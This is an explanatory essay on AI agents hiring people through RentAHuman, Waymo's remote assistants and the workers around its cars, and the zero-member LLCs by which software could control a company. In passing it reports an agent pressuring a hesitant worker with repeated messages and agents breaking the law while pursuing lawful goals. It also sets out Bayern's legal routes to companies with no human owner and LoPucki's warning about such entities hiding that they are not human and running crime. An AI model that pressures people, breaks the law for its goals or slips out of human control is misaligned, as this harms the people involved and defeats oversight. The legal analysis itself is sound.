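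WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried the site as a worker in February and had earned nothing after two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. At first, no agents contacted him, even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and got no answer. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. A third job, putting up flyers, also came to nothing. Rogers suspected that people at start-ups were steering many of the supposedly independent agents to promote their companies.

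Publicity certainly explains some of the demand. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early task that offered $100 to hold up a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", and Futurism later called sign-holding the site's go-to gig. According to Artificial Studio (2026), an AI vendor's blog, the German newspaper Die Zeit investigated the site and disputed that agents were hiring people at all. That claim goes further than the other evidence supports. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low, and paid someone to deliver more, which is the kind of work the site is meant for.

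Tani told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every 107 people registered. The public postings suggest fewer, since clients had marked only 37 of the February postings as completed, and 35 of those showed no place filled. Some of the missing jobs may be direct bookings, which are not posted publicly. Rival sites have hardly any business. YeckehZaare found one posting on Human Pages in May and none in August, and RentHuman.com had earned $92 in total by late November, according to TrustMRR's *RentHuman.com*.

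### What the competition does to pay

The typical posting in February had 29 applicants, which is plenty for an agent that needs somebody and doesn't care who. A small model shows how much the number matters. Suppose the least that each applicant would accept for an errand lies somewhere between $5 and $50, with every amount equally likely. If the agent lets the applicants underbid one another, the price falls until the second-cheapest person drops out. With *n* applicants, that happens on average at

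5 + 45 × 2 / (*n* + 1) dollars.

The price is $35 with two applicants, $20 with five and $8 with 29. If the cheapest of the 29 refuses to work for an AI, the price rises by $1.50, to $9.50. If there are only two applicants and one refuses, the other can charge up to what the errand is worth to the agent.

Prices on RentAHuman have not fallen that far. The median in February was $25 per person, although 37.5% of postings offered less than $10. Clients usually set a fixed price in advance and don't run auctions. Clients who want someone to hold a sign may also be willing to pay $100, because a generous price makes a better story. Rogers's experience at $5 an hour suggests that few agents were comparing prices.

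Because many people compete for each job on RentAHuman, workers can spend far more time applying than working. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting totals for applications and for filled places, but every combination of their figures gives more than 100 applications per filled place. If an application takes five minutes and a job takes an hour, someone who needs 100 applications to get one $25 job spends more than nine hours in total and earns about $2.70 an hour. Hara, Adams and colleagues found similar earnings on an older marketplace for small online jobs in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers’ Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. They recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks, and the median worker earned about $2 an hour.

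Workers who compete this hard may also accept worse conditions. In the May data, 31% of tasks required proof of the worker's identity, 24% required workers to use or verify their own account, and 19% involved repeated checks. The price does not show these requirements. YeckehZaare found no clear difference in the number of applicants between more and less intrusive tasks after allowing for how long each posting had been online.

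In the model, any applicant can do the job, but that often isn't true of physical work. Gadget Review reports that a $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office drew 30 applicants but remained undone. In February, 92% of postings allowed remote work, so applicants from Pakistan and Canada could compete for the same task. But when one agent posted a job to hand its user a cold Pepsi at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 that evening, only people in the city could do it.

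Several things could shift bargaining power back to workers:

- **Licences.** An agent that needs a notary or an electrician can't use the other 28 applicants. If only two of the 29 hold the licence, the price in the model goes from $8 back to $35.
- **Reputation.** An agent can't easily tell from a profile who will turn up, so it should pay more for someone with a record of turning up. On RentAHuman a verified account costs $9.99 a month, which is weak evidence of reliability. A good record also usually stays with the site where the worker earned it, so it ties the worker to that site.
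- **Scarce skills.** One agent offered $90 for a 3D modeller to design a robot shell for it, with exact dimensions and places for the screws. Even that drew 31 applications, though probably not all from people who could do it.
- **Collective refusal.** If all 29 applicants held out for $20, the agent would have to pay $20. But they live in different countries and don't know one another, and each gains by quietly accepting $19. In the US, antitrust law may also treat independent contractors who agree on a minimum price as a cartel.
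- **More agents.** Liteplo's company argues that AI will create demand for more human work. If many agents wanted the same few people in a town, they would have to outbid one another. Starting from 1,800 people per posting, demand has a long way to go.

A legal minimum wage would also set a floor on pay, but it normally protects only people the law counts as workers or employees.

### Who answers for a task

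Sites of this kind usually classify the people on them as independent contractors, who run their own businesses and bear the risks. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* states this, and under Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* neither the client nor the site employs the worker. Taskrabbit also accepts no responsibility for workers' compensation, so a worker injured on a job would normally have to rely on their own insurance or sue whoever was at fault.

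Courts can look past such terms. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, their fares and their access to the app. Courts in Amsterdam and France have recently ruled the other way, in the French case after Uber changed its app. The Iranian lawyer in JURIST argues that AI clients strengthen the case for employment, because a machine that cannot make exceptions specifies tasks more exactly than almost anything else. Luna is some evidence against this, because it kept excusing an employee's lateness at Andon Market. A detailed order also isn't the same as control over a worker, since a customer can specify a wedding cake to the millimetre without employing the baker. People on RentAHuman set their own rates and choose their tasks, so a one-off errand looks like contract work, while a task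 with weeks of repeated checks comes closer to a job.

If a bill goes unpaid, the lawyer says the money might be owed by the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the site. Under the US rules on electronic agents, whoever the agent was acting for would normally owe it, and that is usually the account holder. The worker may have trouble finding out who that is. The TaskRabbit worker in ARC's test thought the client was Mary Brown. On RentAHuman, one account posted tasks under three different names, and hardly anybody owed $25 would hire a lawyer to find out who was behind it.

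Escrow is meant to make lawsuits unnecessary, but it protects only workers the client has formally accepted. As a test, either Mehta or Deshkumar applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The page gained a follower, but the client never accepted the application, so no payment was due.

Cases are harder when a worker does a task that is part of a crime without knowing it. Under the innocent agent principle, a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone else isn't guilty of it, but whoever used them is. The principle doesn't protect people who suspected something and avoided asking, because courts in many countries treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. It also assumes that whoever gives the orders can have a guilty mind, and legally an AI system cannot.

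Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that this leaves a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for cases where an autonomous machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to be responsible. Hired workers widen the gap because so many people contribute to the outcome that none of them is clearly to blame, which business ethicists call the problem of many hands.

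Krook considers three situations. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent breaks the law in pursuing it. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended. In the third, the user wants a crime committed and leaves a team of agents to organise it. The law already covers the third, since a person who intends a crime is guilty of it however many intermediaries they use, though this may be hard to prove. In the second, the difficulty is mainly in identifying the user. Criminal law fails to cover only the first, where the user meant no harm, and even then the victim may be able to sue for negligence. The lawyer in JURIST doubts this, because civil liability depends on what the defendant could have foreseen and nobody can foresee exactly what an agent will ask for. But a person who gives an agent money and lets it hire strangers can foresee that it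 will sometimes ask for something it shouldn't, and a court might find that enough.

To close the gap, Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Users who knowingly get around an AI system's safeguards would commit a separate offence, and developers would be responsible for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Krook considers making AI systems themselves criminally responsible but rejects the idea as impractical.

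If workers were strictly liable, they could be convicted for taking an obviously dubious job, so more of them would refuse such jobs together, without having to organise. But the worker usually knows the least of anyone involved and earns perhaps $25 from the job, while the site's operator can see every task and who posted it. Mehta and Deshkumar applied seven simple rules to the 303 February postings, such as flagging any that asked people to create accounts in bulk. The rules flagged 52 postings, and the researchers judged 51 of those to be abusive. They saw no sign that the site was screening its postings.

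## Waymo: the people behind driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat and is by far the largest robotaxi business in the US. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Luna had to hire people for the physical work in its shop, whereas Waymo's software does the main physical job, driving. Waymo is therefore a good case for measuring how much human work remains after a company automates the task that customers pay for.

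### Remote assistants

When a Waymo car encounters an unclear situation, such as something blocking its lane, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistants. The request goes to an available assistant with the right certification, who might suggest a path around the obstacle. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether a car is clean. The car can follow or reject the advice, and the assistant returns to the pool. Waymo says this typically takes seconds, and that the car usually resolves the problem before the assistant replies. It also says its assistants never steer the cars or watch a particular car throughout its trip.

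On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. The next day Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). TheBlaze reported that he could not say how many.

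Waymo supplied one two weeks later in its letter to Markey. About 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two Philippine cities, where outside vendors oversee them under Waymo's supervision. The Philippine staff need a local driving licence, good English and training in US road rules. A more senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the US and deals with crashes, the police and towing.

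Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla and Zoox told Markey that all their remote staff were in the US. Tesla's staff can also drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph, when everything else has failed. Waymo has a tool that lets the US team move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that giving the car even one extra input is enough to make someone a driver rather than an adviser. Waymo answers that the car decides what to do with the input. This is convincing when a remote assistant is asked whether a passenger has left rubbish on the seat, but less so when the assistant draws the route that the car then takes. The distinction matters legally because a driver needs a licence valid where the car is.

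### How many cars each assistant serves

With 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, there is one for every 43. The number of cars in use per assistant is lower, because many are parked or charging at any moment.

Hours of work give a fairer comparison. With seventy people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. Waymo's cars cover about four million miles a week, so each ride takes about ten miles of driving, including the empty miles between passengers. If the cars average 20 mph, a reasonable assumption for cities, a human driver would have to work half an hour per ride.

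| February 2026 | Remote assistants | Human drivers for the same rides |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per week | 11,760 | 200,000 |
| Hours per thousand rides | 29 | 500 |
| Full-time jobs at 40 hours a week | About 290 | 5,000 |
| Cars per person on duty | 43 in the fleet, 17 in motion | 1 |

On these numbers, advising the cars takes about 6% as much labour as driving them. The share has probably fallen since. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile were dropping and that it would adjust its staff to match, and by June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, the fleet had grown to at least that size. Waymo refused to disclose how often the cars send these requests, calling this a trade secret.

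An average of 17 moving cars per assistant works only while the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. In a statement that Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, reproduces, Waymo explained that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog and delayed responses. About 1,500 cars reportedly stalled, and emergency crews trying to reach robotaxi companies waited up to 53 minutes, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. (Cortese was promoting a bill on the subject.)

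A simple calculation reproduces the size of the delay. If 1,500 cars each need one answer, and 70 assistants take a minute over each, the last car waits about 21 minutes. By then some of the first cars will have reached another traffic light that is out. Remote advice is a bottleneck task, one that people must still do and that limits output however cheap the other tasks become. Waymo can remove the bottleneck by making the cars better at junctions where the lights are out or by employing assistants who are idle on most days. It has reason to prefer the first, which avoids paying idle staff.

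### Depots, doors and tow trucks

The 70 assistants are a small part of the workforce. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners and other service staff, security guards, supervisors, the building workers who construct its depots, and professional drivers who test the technology. Waymo's partner companies employ many of these workers. In the letter, Waymo promises a total of "thousands of jobs" but gives no headcounts or wages for these groups.

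Without that headcount, nobody can calculate the total labour per ride from Waymo's figures. If Waymo needed 2,000 full-time depot workers, the total with remote assistants would be about 2,300, less than half of the 5,000 drivers. With 4,700 depot workers, there would be no saving in labour. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because drivers who use their own cars also clean and refuel them and take them to the garage, unpaid.

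A Waymo car cannot leave with a door open, and passengers sometimes walk off without closing it, so Waymo pays strangers to do it. In a pilot in Atlanta with the delivery company DoorDash, couriers were offered $6.25 to go to a car and close its door, plus $5 after proving they had done it, according to Engadget's *DoorDashers are getting paid to close Waymo's self-driving car doors*. In Los Angeles, Waymo has used Honk, an app for tow-truck drivers. Fortune (2026) reports that these drivers have earned up to $24 for closing a door and up to $80 for a tow. As on RentAHuman, people nearby are paid to do small jobs for a machine, but here an identifiable company owes them the money.

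Couriers can't make a living from closing car doors. A job that pays $11.25 might take fifteen minutes, which is a good hourly rate, but there may not be another one nearby that day. The work may not last long either, since Euronews (2026) reports that the two companies expect future Waymo cars to have automated doors.

Waymo has replaced a job that one person could do all day with several kinds of work, some of it split into much smaller tasks and some of it done far away. A taxi driver in Phoenix has to be there, but someone who helps a car remotely can work from elsewhere. The Philippine jobs very likely pay less than driving in the US, although Waymo hasn't published the wages. The depot jobs are local and often full-time, and a mechanic or electrician may well earn more than a driver did. A driver who loses work to Waymo will not necessarily get one of those jobs.

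### Who holds the permit and who gets the ticket

Waymo provides the legal standing its cars need to operate. In September 2021 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave it a deployment permit that allows it to charge for driverless services (California DMV, 2021). It needs separate authorisation from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. State law also requires the manufacturer to certify that its cars meet safety standards and to hold $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof that it can insure itself. People who get hurt sue the company. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a cyclist sued in June 2025 after a passenger opened the door of a Waymo car into her path. She claimed that the car had stopped in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane.

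Until recently, police in California could issue a traffic ticket only to a licensed person. In 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and stopped it, but there was nobody to cite.

Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. Under California's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours and can contest it. The section sets no fine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), the DMV reviews the incident, decides what the company has to fix, and can restrict or suspend the permit if the problem continues.

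A human driver who makes an illegal U-turn is penalised at once, but at worst loses their licence. Waymo may face no penalty for a single illegal U-turn, but repeating the mistake puts its whole California fleet at risk, because all the cars run the same software under the same permit.

### The freeway ban

The DMV used that power in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the DMV modified Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and rides. The DMV described the cars as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

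Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides once that year, in May, after similar incidents. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the problem, and later resumed the rides. The DMV found that these corrections had not worked. It will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

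The California DMV has authority only within the state, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars, including more than 1,000 in Los Angeles, still carry passengers on ordinary streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo can still test on California's freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the ban has for now put human drivers back in some of its cars.

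Remote assistants are a poor safeguard against this type of error. They respond when a car requests help, and a car that fails to recognise a closed road is unlikely to request it. Someone watching each car continuously might catch the mistake, but that would take far more staff.

### Laws that require people

California already requires some of this labour. Under *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (AGORA, 2024), the law that created the new notices, a person must answer the manufacturer's emergency line within 30 seconds whenever its driverless cars are on the road, and must be able to immobilise a car or get it moving.

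Senator Cortese wanted to go much further. "If you don't have a driver in the car, where is the nearest human?" he asked in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. An earlier version of his bill, SB 1246, would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, according to an analysis by a California Legislature committee. If that rule had counted every car, Los Angeles alone would have needed more than 330 people on duty, nearly five times as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide in February. That version of the bill would also have required remote assistants to work in the US.

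Legislators dropped both requirements before the governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), only remote drivers must be in the US, and a remote driver is someone who brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. Waymo's Philippine assistants fall outside that definition if they do only what Waymo describes. Even if a court accepted Koopman's broader idea of driving in other cases, it would have to apply the statute's narrower definition here.

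The law, which takes effect in July 2028, will create some local work. When a car is stuck or blocks traffic, its manufacturer must immediately send a technician employed by the manufacturer or a qualifying contractor. A city can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

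A door left open also immobilises a car. If courts read the law that way, Waymo would have to send someone from an approved firm to close it instead of relying on a passing DoorDash courier. Whoever did the job would be paid more, and Waymo would have another reason to buy doors that close themselves.

### What has happened to ride-hail drivers

Most of the available evidence on drivers comes from Gridwise, a company that analyses their trip and pay data. Its early figures showed that between July 2024 and July 2025, hourly pay rose by 1.0% nationally but fell in four cities with robotaxis, by 3.8% in Phoenix, 4.7% in Los Angeles, 5.3% in Austin and 6.9% in San Francisco, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. In January 2026 Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported that trips per hour were falling nearly twice as fast in cities with robotaxis,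 and that hourly pay was down in three of the five it studied.

The fall in Austin is a reason to doubt that robotaxis caused all of this. The Rideshare Guy notes that Waymo had only about 100 cars there. At Waymo's February 2026 average of 19 rides per car per day, those cars would have given about 1,900 rides a day in a city of nearly a million people. That seems too few to cut every driver's pay by 5%.

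Newer data suggest the opposite, at least in San Francisco. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that drivers there earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024. The typical passenger still paid $16.95, but the ride-hail platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip. The platforms' share of the fare fell in all five robotaxi cities and rose in the rest of the country.

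If drivers received the whole $1.46 per trip, that would explain much of the increase. Uber and Lyft may be giving up part of their margin to keep drivers without charging more than Waymo. But earnings per quarter can also rise because people drive longer hours, or because the lowest earners have stopped driving and no longer appear in the data. Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. A stronger test would compare neighbourhoods just inside and just outside Waymo's service area, before and after it opened.

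In a working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin model a platform that uses both human drivers and driverless cars. They find that a badly managed transition can lower drivers' income and make the service worse for passengers. The result is theoretical, and they did not measure whether this has happened.

The number of drivers is harder to track than their pay. Employment in San Francisco's taxi and limousine firms grew by 7% in 2024, when Waymo was already operating there, according to official data. But these payroll counts usually leave out independent contractors, as most ride-hail drivers are. Many also drive only a little. Uber paid about $20.8 billion to some 8.8 million drivers worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, an average of less than $2,400 each. When robotaxis take business from such drivers, nobody is dismissed, and the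 drivers simply get fewer rides or stop using the app.

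## The zero-member LLC: a company with no human owner

Andon Labs, which owns the company behind Luna's shop, and Waymo, which holds the permit for its cars, both ultimately have human owners. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law doesn't require a company to have them. In his view, a limited liability company (LLC) can lose its last owner and carry on under the control of software. The software would then have nearly everything that a legal person has, without any legislature having granted it.

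Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, claims only the basic capacities of a legal person for the software and leaves constitutional rights aside.

### How the owner leaves

The owners of an LLC are called its members, and their operating agreement, a private contract, sets out who makes which decisions. The agreement can make decisions depend on a computer program's output. Some firms already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and nobody follows in detail, and the results still bind the owners.

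Suppose Ana wants to leave her mug shop to the AI agent that runs it. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. Ana forms an LLC, files the papers with the state and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what the software decides, within any limits she sets.
3. She transfers to the company the computer that the software runs on and any rights she has in the software.
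4. She withdraws as a member, and nobody replaces her.

The company still owns the mugs, can order more and can take a supplier to court. Legally, the software is the company's property, even though it makes all the company's decisions. Step 4 matters because a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits.

The software can be simple. One of Bayern's examples is a program that brokers cloud computing, and he requires only that a court can verify what the program decided. The company does need a way to answer lawsuits, since a defendant that fails to respond loses by default. Before she leaves, Ana could pay a lawyer whose only power is to defend the company.

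### The clock on a company without members

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA). Under RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default rule, so Ana could change or delete it in the operating agreement. The 90-day rule isn't on RULLCA's list of rules that no agreement can override.

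Bayern also relies on several state statutes:

| Statute | Rule for companies without members |
|---|---|
| RULLCA | Dissolution after 90 days by default; a company can form before it has a member |
| New York | 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement" |
| Virginia | A company can form without members, and the statute sets no default time limit |
| North Carolina | The legislature dropped an older requirement for at least one initial member |
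| Minnesota | 90 days by default, but the clock starts only after a first member has joined |
| Vermont | Blockchain technology may govern an LLC "in whole or in part" |

Some of these provisions exist for "shelf" companies, which a formation firm sets up and holds until a client wants one. Bayern accepts this, but uses the provisions to show that legislators knew an LLC could exist without members. However, a company waiting for its first owner differs from one whose last owner has left for good. Virginia's statute probably helps him most. New York's wording seems more like a period for finding a new member, and a judge might reject an agreement that set it at a thousand years. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, builds on Bayern's work but calls his reading of both New York's law and the uniform act questionable.

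Bayern adds that dissolution only starts a winding-up period, which can last for years and during which the company can still sue and be sued. This wouldn't help Ana's agent much. A company that is winding up is supposed to collect what it is owed, pay its debts and close, so it couldn't go on selling mugs indefinitely.

### Scherer's objections

Bayern's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Scherer first points out that New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in his view a company stops being an LLC once it has no members. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute covers companies with no members.

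Scherer also infers from RULLCA that either members or managers must run an LLC. But RULLCA defines a member-managed company as any company that isn't manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers is technically member-managed. Scherer also cites the New York statute's reference to a manager as "him or her" as evidence that managers must be human. Bayern points out that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Bayern is more convincing on these textual points.

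Scherer's other objection is harder to answer. Courts avoid reading statutes in ways that lead to absurd results, and he thinks a company with no owner that is controlled by a machine is such a result. Bayern asks what a judge would do about it. He imagines a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours find out that a robot controls the company. They have suffered no legal wrong. A court that undid the sale would have to decide whether the seller gets the house back and keeps the money too. Bayern adds that single-owner companies also once looked like an abuse of a loophole.

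The example favours the memberless company, because the seller got paid and nobody got hurt. A judge is more likely to see such a company when it can't pay a debt, and a creditor would have much better grounds to sue than the neighbours. The court might then decide that Ana had never really left, or hold her responsible for setting the company up. Bayern and Scherer are both predicting what judges would do, and neither relies on a ruling about a company like this.

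Bayern needs to be right in only one state, because the law of the state where a company forms governs its internal affairs, and other states generally respect that. Ana could form the company in Virginia and sell mugs in California.

### If a court insists on members

A founder could also supply members with no real power. In one version, Ana forms two LLCs, each with an operating agreement that defers to the software. She makes each company a member of the other and then withdraws from both. LoPucki, who calls such a pair a "dyad", accepts that this works even under the statutes where he doubts an LLC can stay memberless. Corporate law normally stops companies from voting shares they hold in each other, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

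In another version, the human members stay but can't intervene. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven refusals would block a change, and he suggests paying 20 members to promise to vote no. He thinks four supporters of the project would also be enough, if they had to act unanimously and had promised not to interfere.

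That smaller group looks fragile. If the company had $1 million in the bank, the four could amend the agreement and take $250,000 each. The only party likely to sue them for breaking their promise would be the company, which they would by then control.

### Who shows identification and who owes tax

All of this concerns the company's internal affairs. Banks and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have their own rules, which do require a human being.

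Federal rules require banks to identify the people behind a business account. Vantage Bank's *Who's Behind the Business?* asks for details of every owner with at least 25% of the equity and of one "control person", such as a chief executive or manager. A memberless LLC has no owners to report, but it still needs a control person. Chase's *You can open your LLC account at your nearest branch* also requires all the members of a member-managed LLC to attend. A member that is itself a company has to send a representative, and this would apply to Bayern's pair of LLCs. Ana could open the account before she withdraws, but the bank may later ask for updated information.

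The IRS has a similar rule for the employer identification number (EIN), the tax number that a business needs for most purposes. The application names a "responsible party" who controls the business, and since 2019 this has had to be an individual with their own taxpayer number. A business has 60 days to report a change of responsible party. When Ana withdraws, the company has to name another individual to the IRS, even if nobody replaces her in the company.

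An LLC's default income tax treatment depends on how many members it has. A sole member reports the company's profit on their own tax return, and an LLC with two or more members is taxed as a partnership. The default rules have no category for an LLC with no members. They also give an odd result for Bayern's pair, since each company would report the other's profit. Ana's best option is probably to have the company taxed as a corporation before she leaves. The company itself would then owe 21% federal tax on its profits, but an authorised officer would have to sign the return.

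Even Bayern's company therefore needs a human intermediary, a person who carries out, signs or answers for something that an AI system has decided. The agent could pay someone to be its officer and control person. Unlike an owner, that person would have no claim on the profits, and the agent could replace them. But few people would sign a tax return under penalty of perjury for a company they can't control unless the pay was good.

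### Companies that agents form

Several services in 2026 offer to form companies for AI agents, and the ones that explain their legal arrangements rely on a human owner.

Labasky's *Clawprint* advertises an add-on with which an agent can order an LLC, an EIN and a bank account in three to ten days, for about $150 plus $10 a month. A human sponsor must be the legal owner, pass an identity check and supply a Social Security number. The operating agreement then delegates authority to the agent. The listing shows no installations, which suggests little demand, and the hosting site has flagged the software as suspicious.

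*Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes forming a Delaware LLC, opening a bank account and sending an invoice in a single conversation with Anthropic's chatbot. A human was needed only to name the owner and pass an identity check. Crawford writes for Meow, which provided the bank account, so the piece is partly an advertisement.

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, which sells financial services for AI agents, claimed that its agent Manfred had become the first AI agent to form a company without direct instruction. According to JBizNews, the company is Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio. The names come from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which Aineko is Manfred's robot cat.

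Manfred filled in the IRS form online, received an EIN within seconds and opened an insured bank account, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026). The bank received the legally required identity information, but BlockEden.xyz doesn't say whose it was. Given the rules on responsible parties and control persons, it very likely belonged to someone at ClawBank. Even if Manfred did all the paperwork, that doesn't make it independent of people.

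ClawBank later announced that two incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Its founder, Justice Conder, says he told them only to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something", according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*. Both agents were ClawBank's own, so it is hard to tell whether an outside firm would have agreed to the deal.

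### Companies run by code

Clawprint registers its companies as Wyoming DAO LLCs. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through rules in code, usually by letting holders of its digital tokens vote. *Legal Personhood* (Martin, 2025) lists five states with company laws for DAOs. Utah and New Hampshire treat a DAO as a legal person in its own right, while Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont let an LLC use code for its governance.

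Martin thinks AI systems could use these laws to get "legal personality by proxy". In Tennessee, a person would first help form a DAO in which AI systems held most of the votes. That DAO would vote to form a second one and hire a lawyer to file the papers. The state's DAO law lets any "person" form a DAO, and elsewhere in Tennessee's code that word includes companies.

The plan still needs a human to start it, and a member has to sign the second filing. The votes are also legally doubtful, because a program can hold the cryptographic key to a token but can't own the token. A court might well decide that the votes belong to whoever runs the program.

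The chatbot Truth Terminal attracted real money, but a person still oversaw it. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, built it and let it post on social media. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That autumn it promoted Goatseus Maximus, a joke cryptocurrency that someone else had created and whose total value briefly passed $1 billion. Admirers sent the chatbot enough tokens to bring its holdings above $1 million on paper. Ayrey reviewed its posts and set up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to look after its assets.

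| Case | Legal owner | Who passes the identity check | Who probably owes income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawprint | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor |
| Crawford's LLC | Crawford | Crawford | Crawford |
| Manfred's Aineko LLC | Not published | An unnamed individual | The owner, or the company if taxed as a corporation |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey or his non-profit | Ayrey or others at the non-profit | Ayrey or the non-profit |
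| Bayern's LLC | Nobody | A hired control person | The company, if taxed as a corporation |

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, agrees with Bayern that software can control a company and thinks this is dangerous. He calls a company an algorithmic entity if software makes its decisions without human participation. The company gives the software an identity, so the software can trade, build up wealth and hide that it isn't human. He expects such entities to do best in crime, because software can't be arrested or deterred by prison, and it can copy itself. One of his examples is an entity that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through shell companies.

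The example of an assassination business doesn't show much about what an LLC adds. Such a business can't enforce its contracts in court, software can collect cryptocurrency without a company, and criminals already use shell companies. An LLC adds most in ordinary commerce, where landlords, banks and employees want a legal person to deal with.

A zero-member LLC can also cause problems in ordinary commerce if it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. The threat of a lawsuit then does little to deter it. Suppose Ana withdraws and leaves $2,000 in the company. A mug's handle then breaks, and a scalded customer wins $40,000 in court but can collect at most $2,000. The same can happen with a human owner, but an owner has a business to lose, and a court can sometimes make owners pay if they emptied the company to avoid its debts. With no current owner, the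 court could only consider what Ana did before she left.

LoPucki also doubts that governments could stop algorithmic entities, because most states don't ask who owns the companies they register. When he wrote, a bill requiring companies to disclose their owners had been stuck in Congress for nine years. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so company registration in the states remains much as he described it.

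The states also compete for company fees, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. LoPucki reports that company fees and taxes made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. They now bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware.

### Delaware's company with an AI manager

Delaware is considering a company form for AI agents. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a committee in June 2026 that a new form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", much as LoPucki would expect. Argentine legislators are considering a bill for companies run by AI, and Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose a corporation that humans own and AI systems run.

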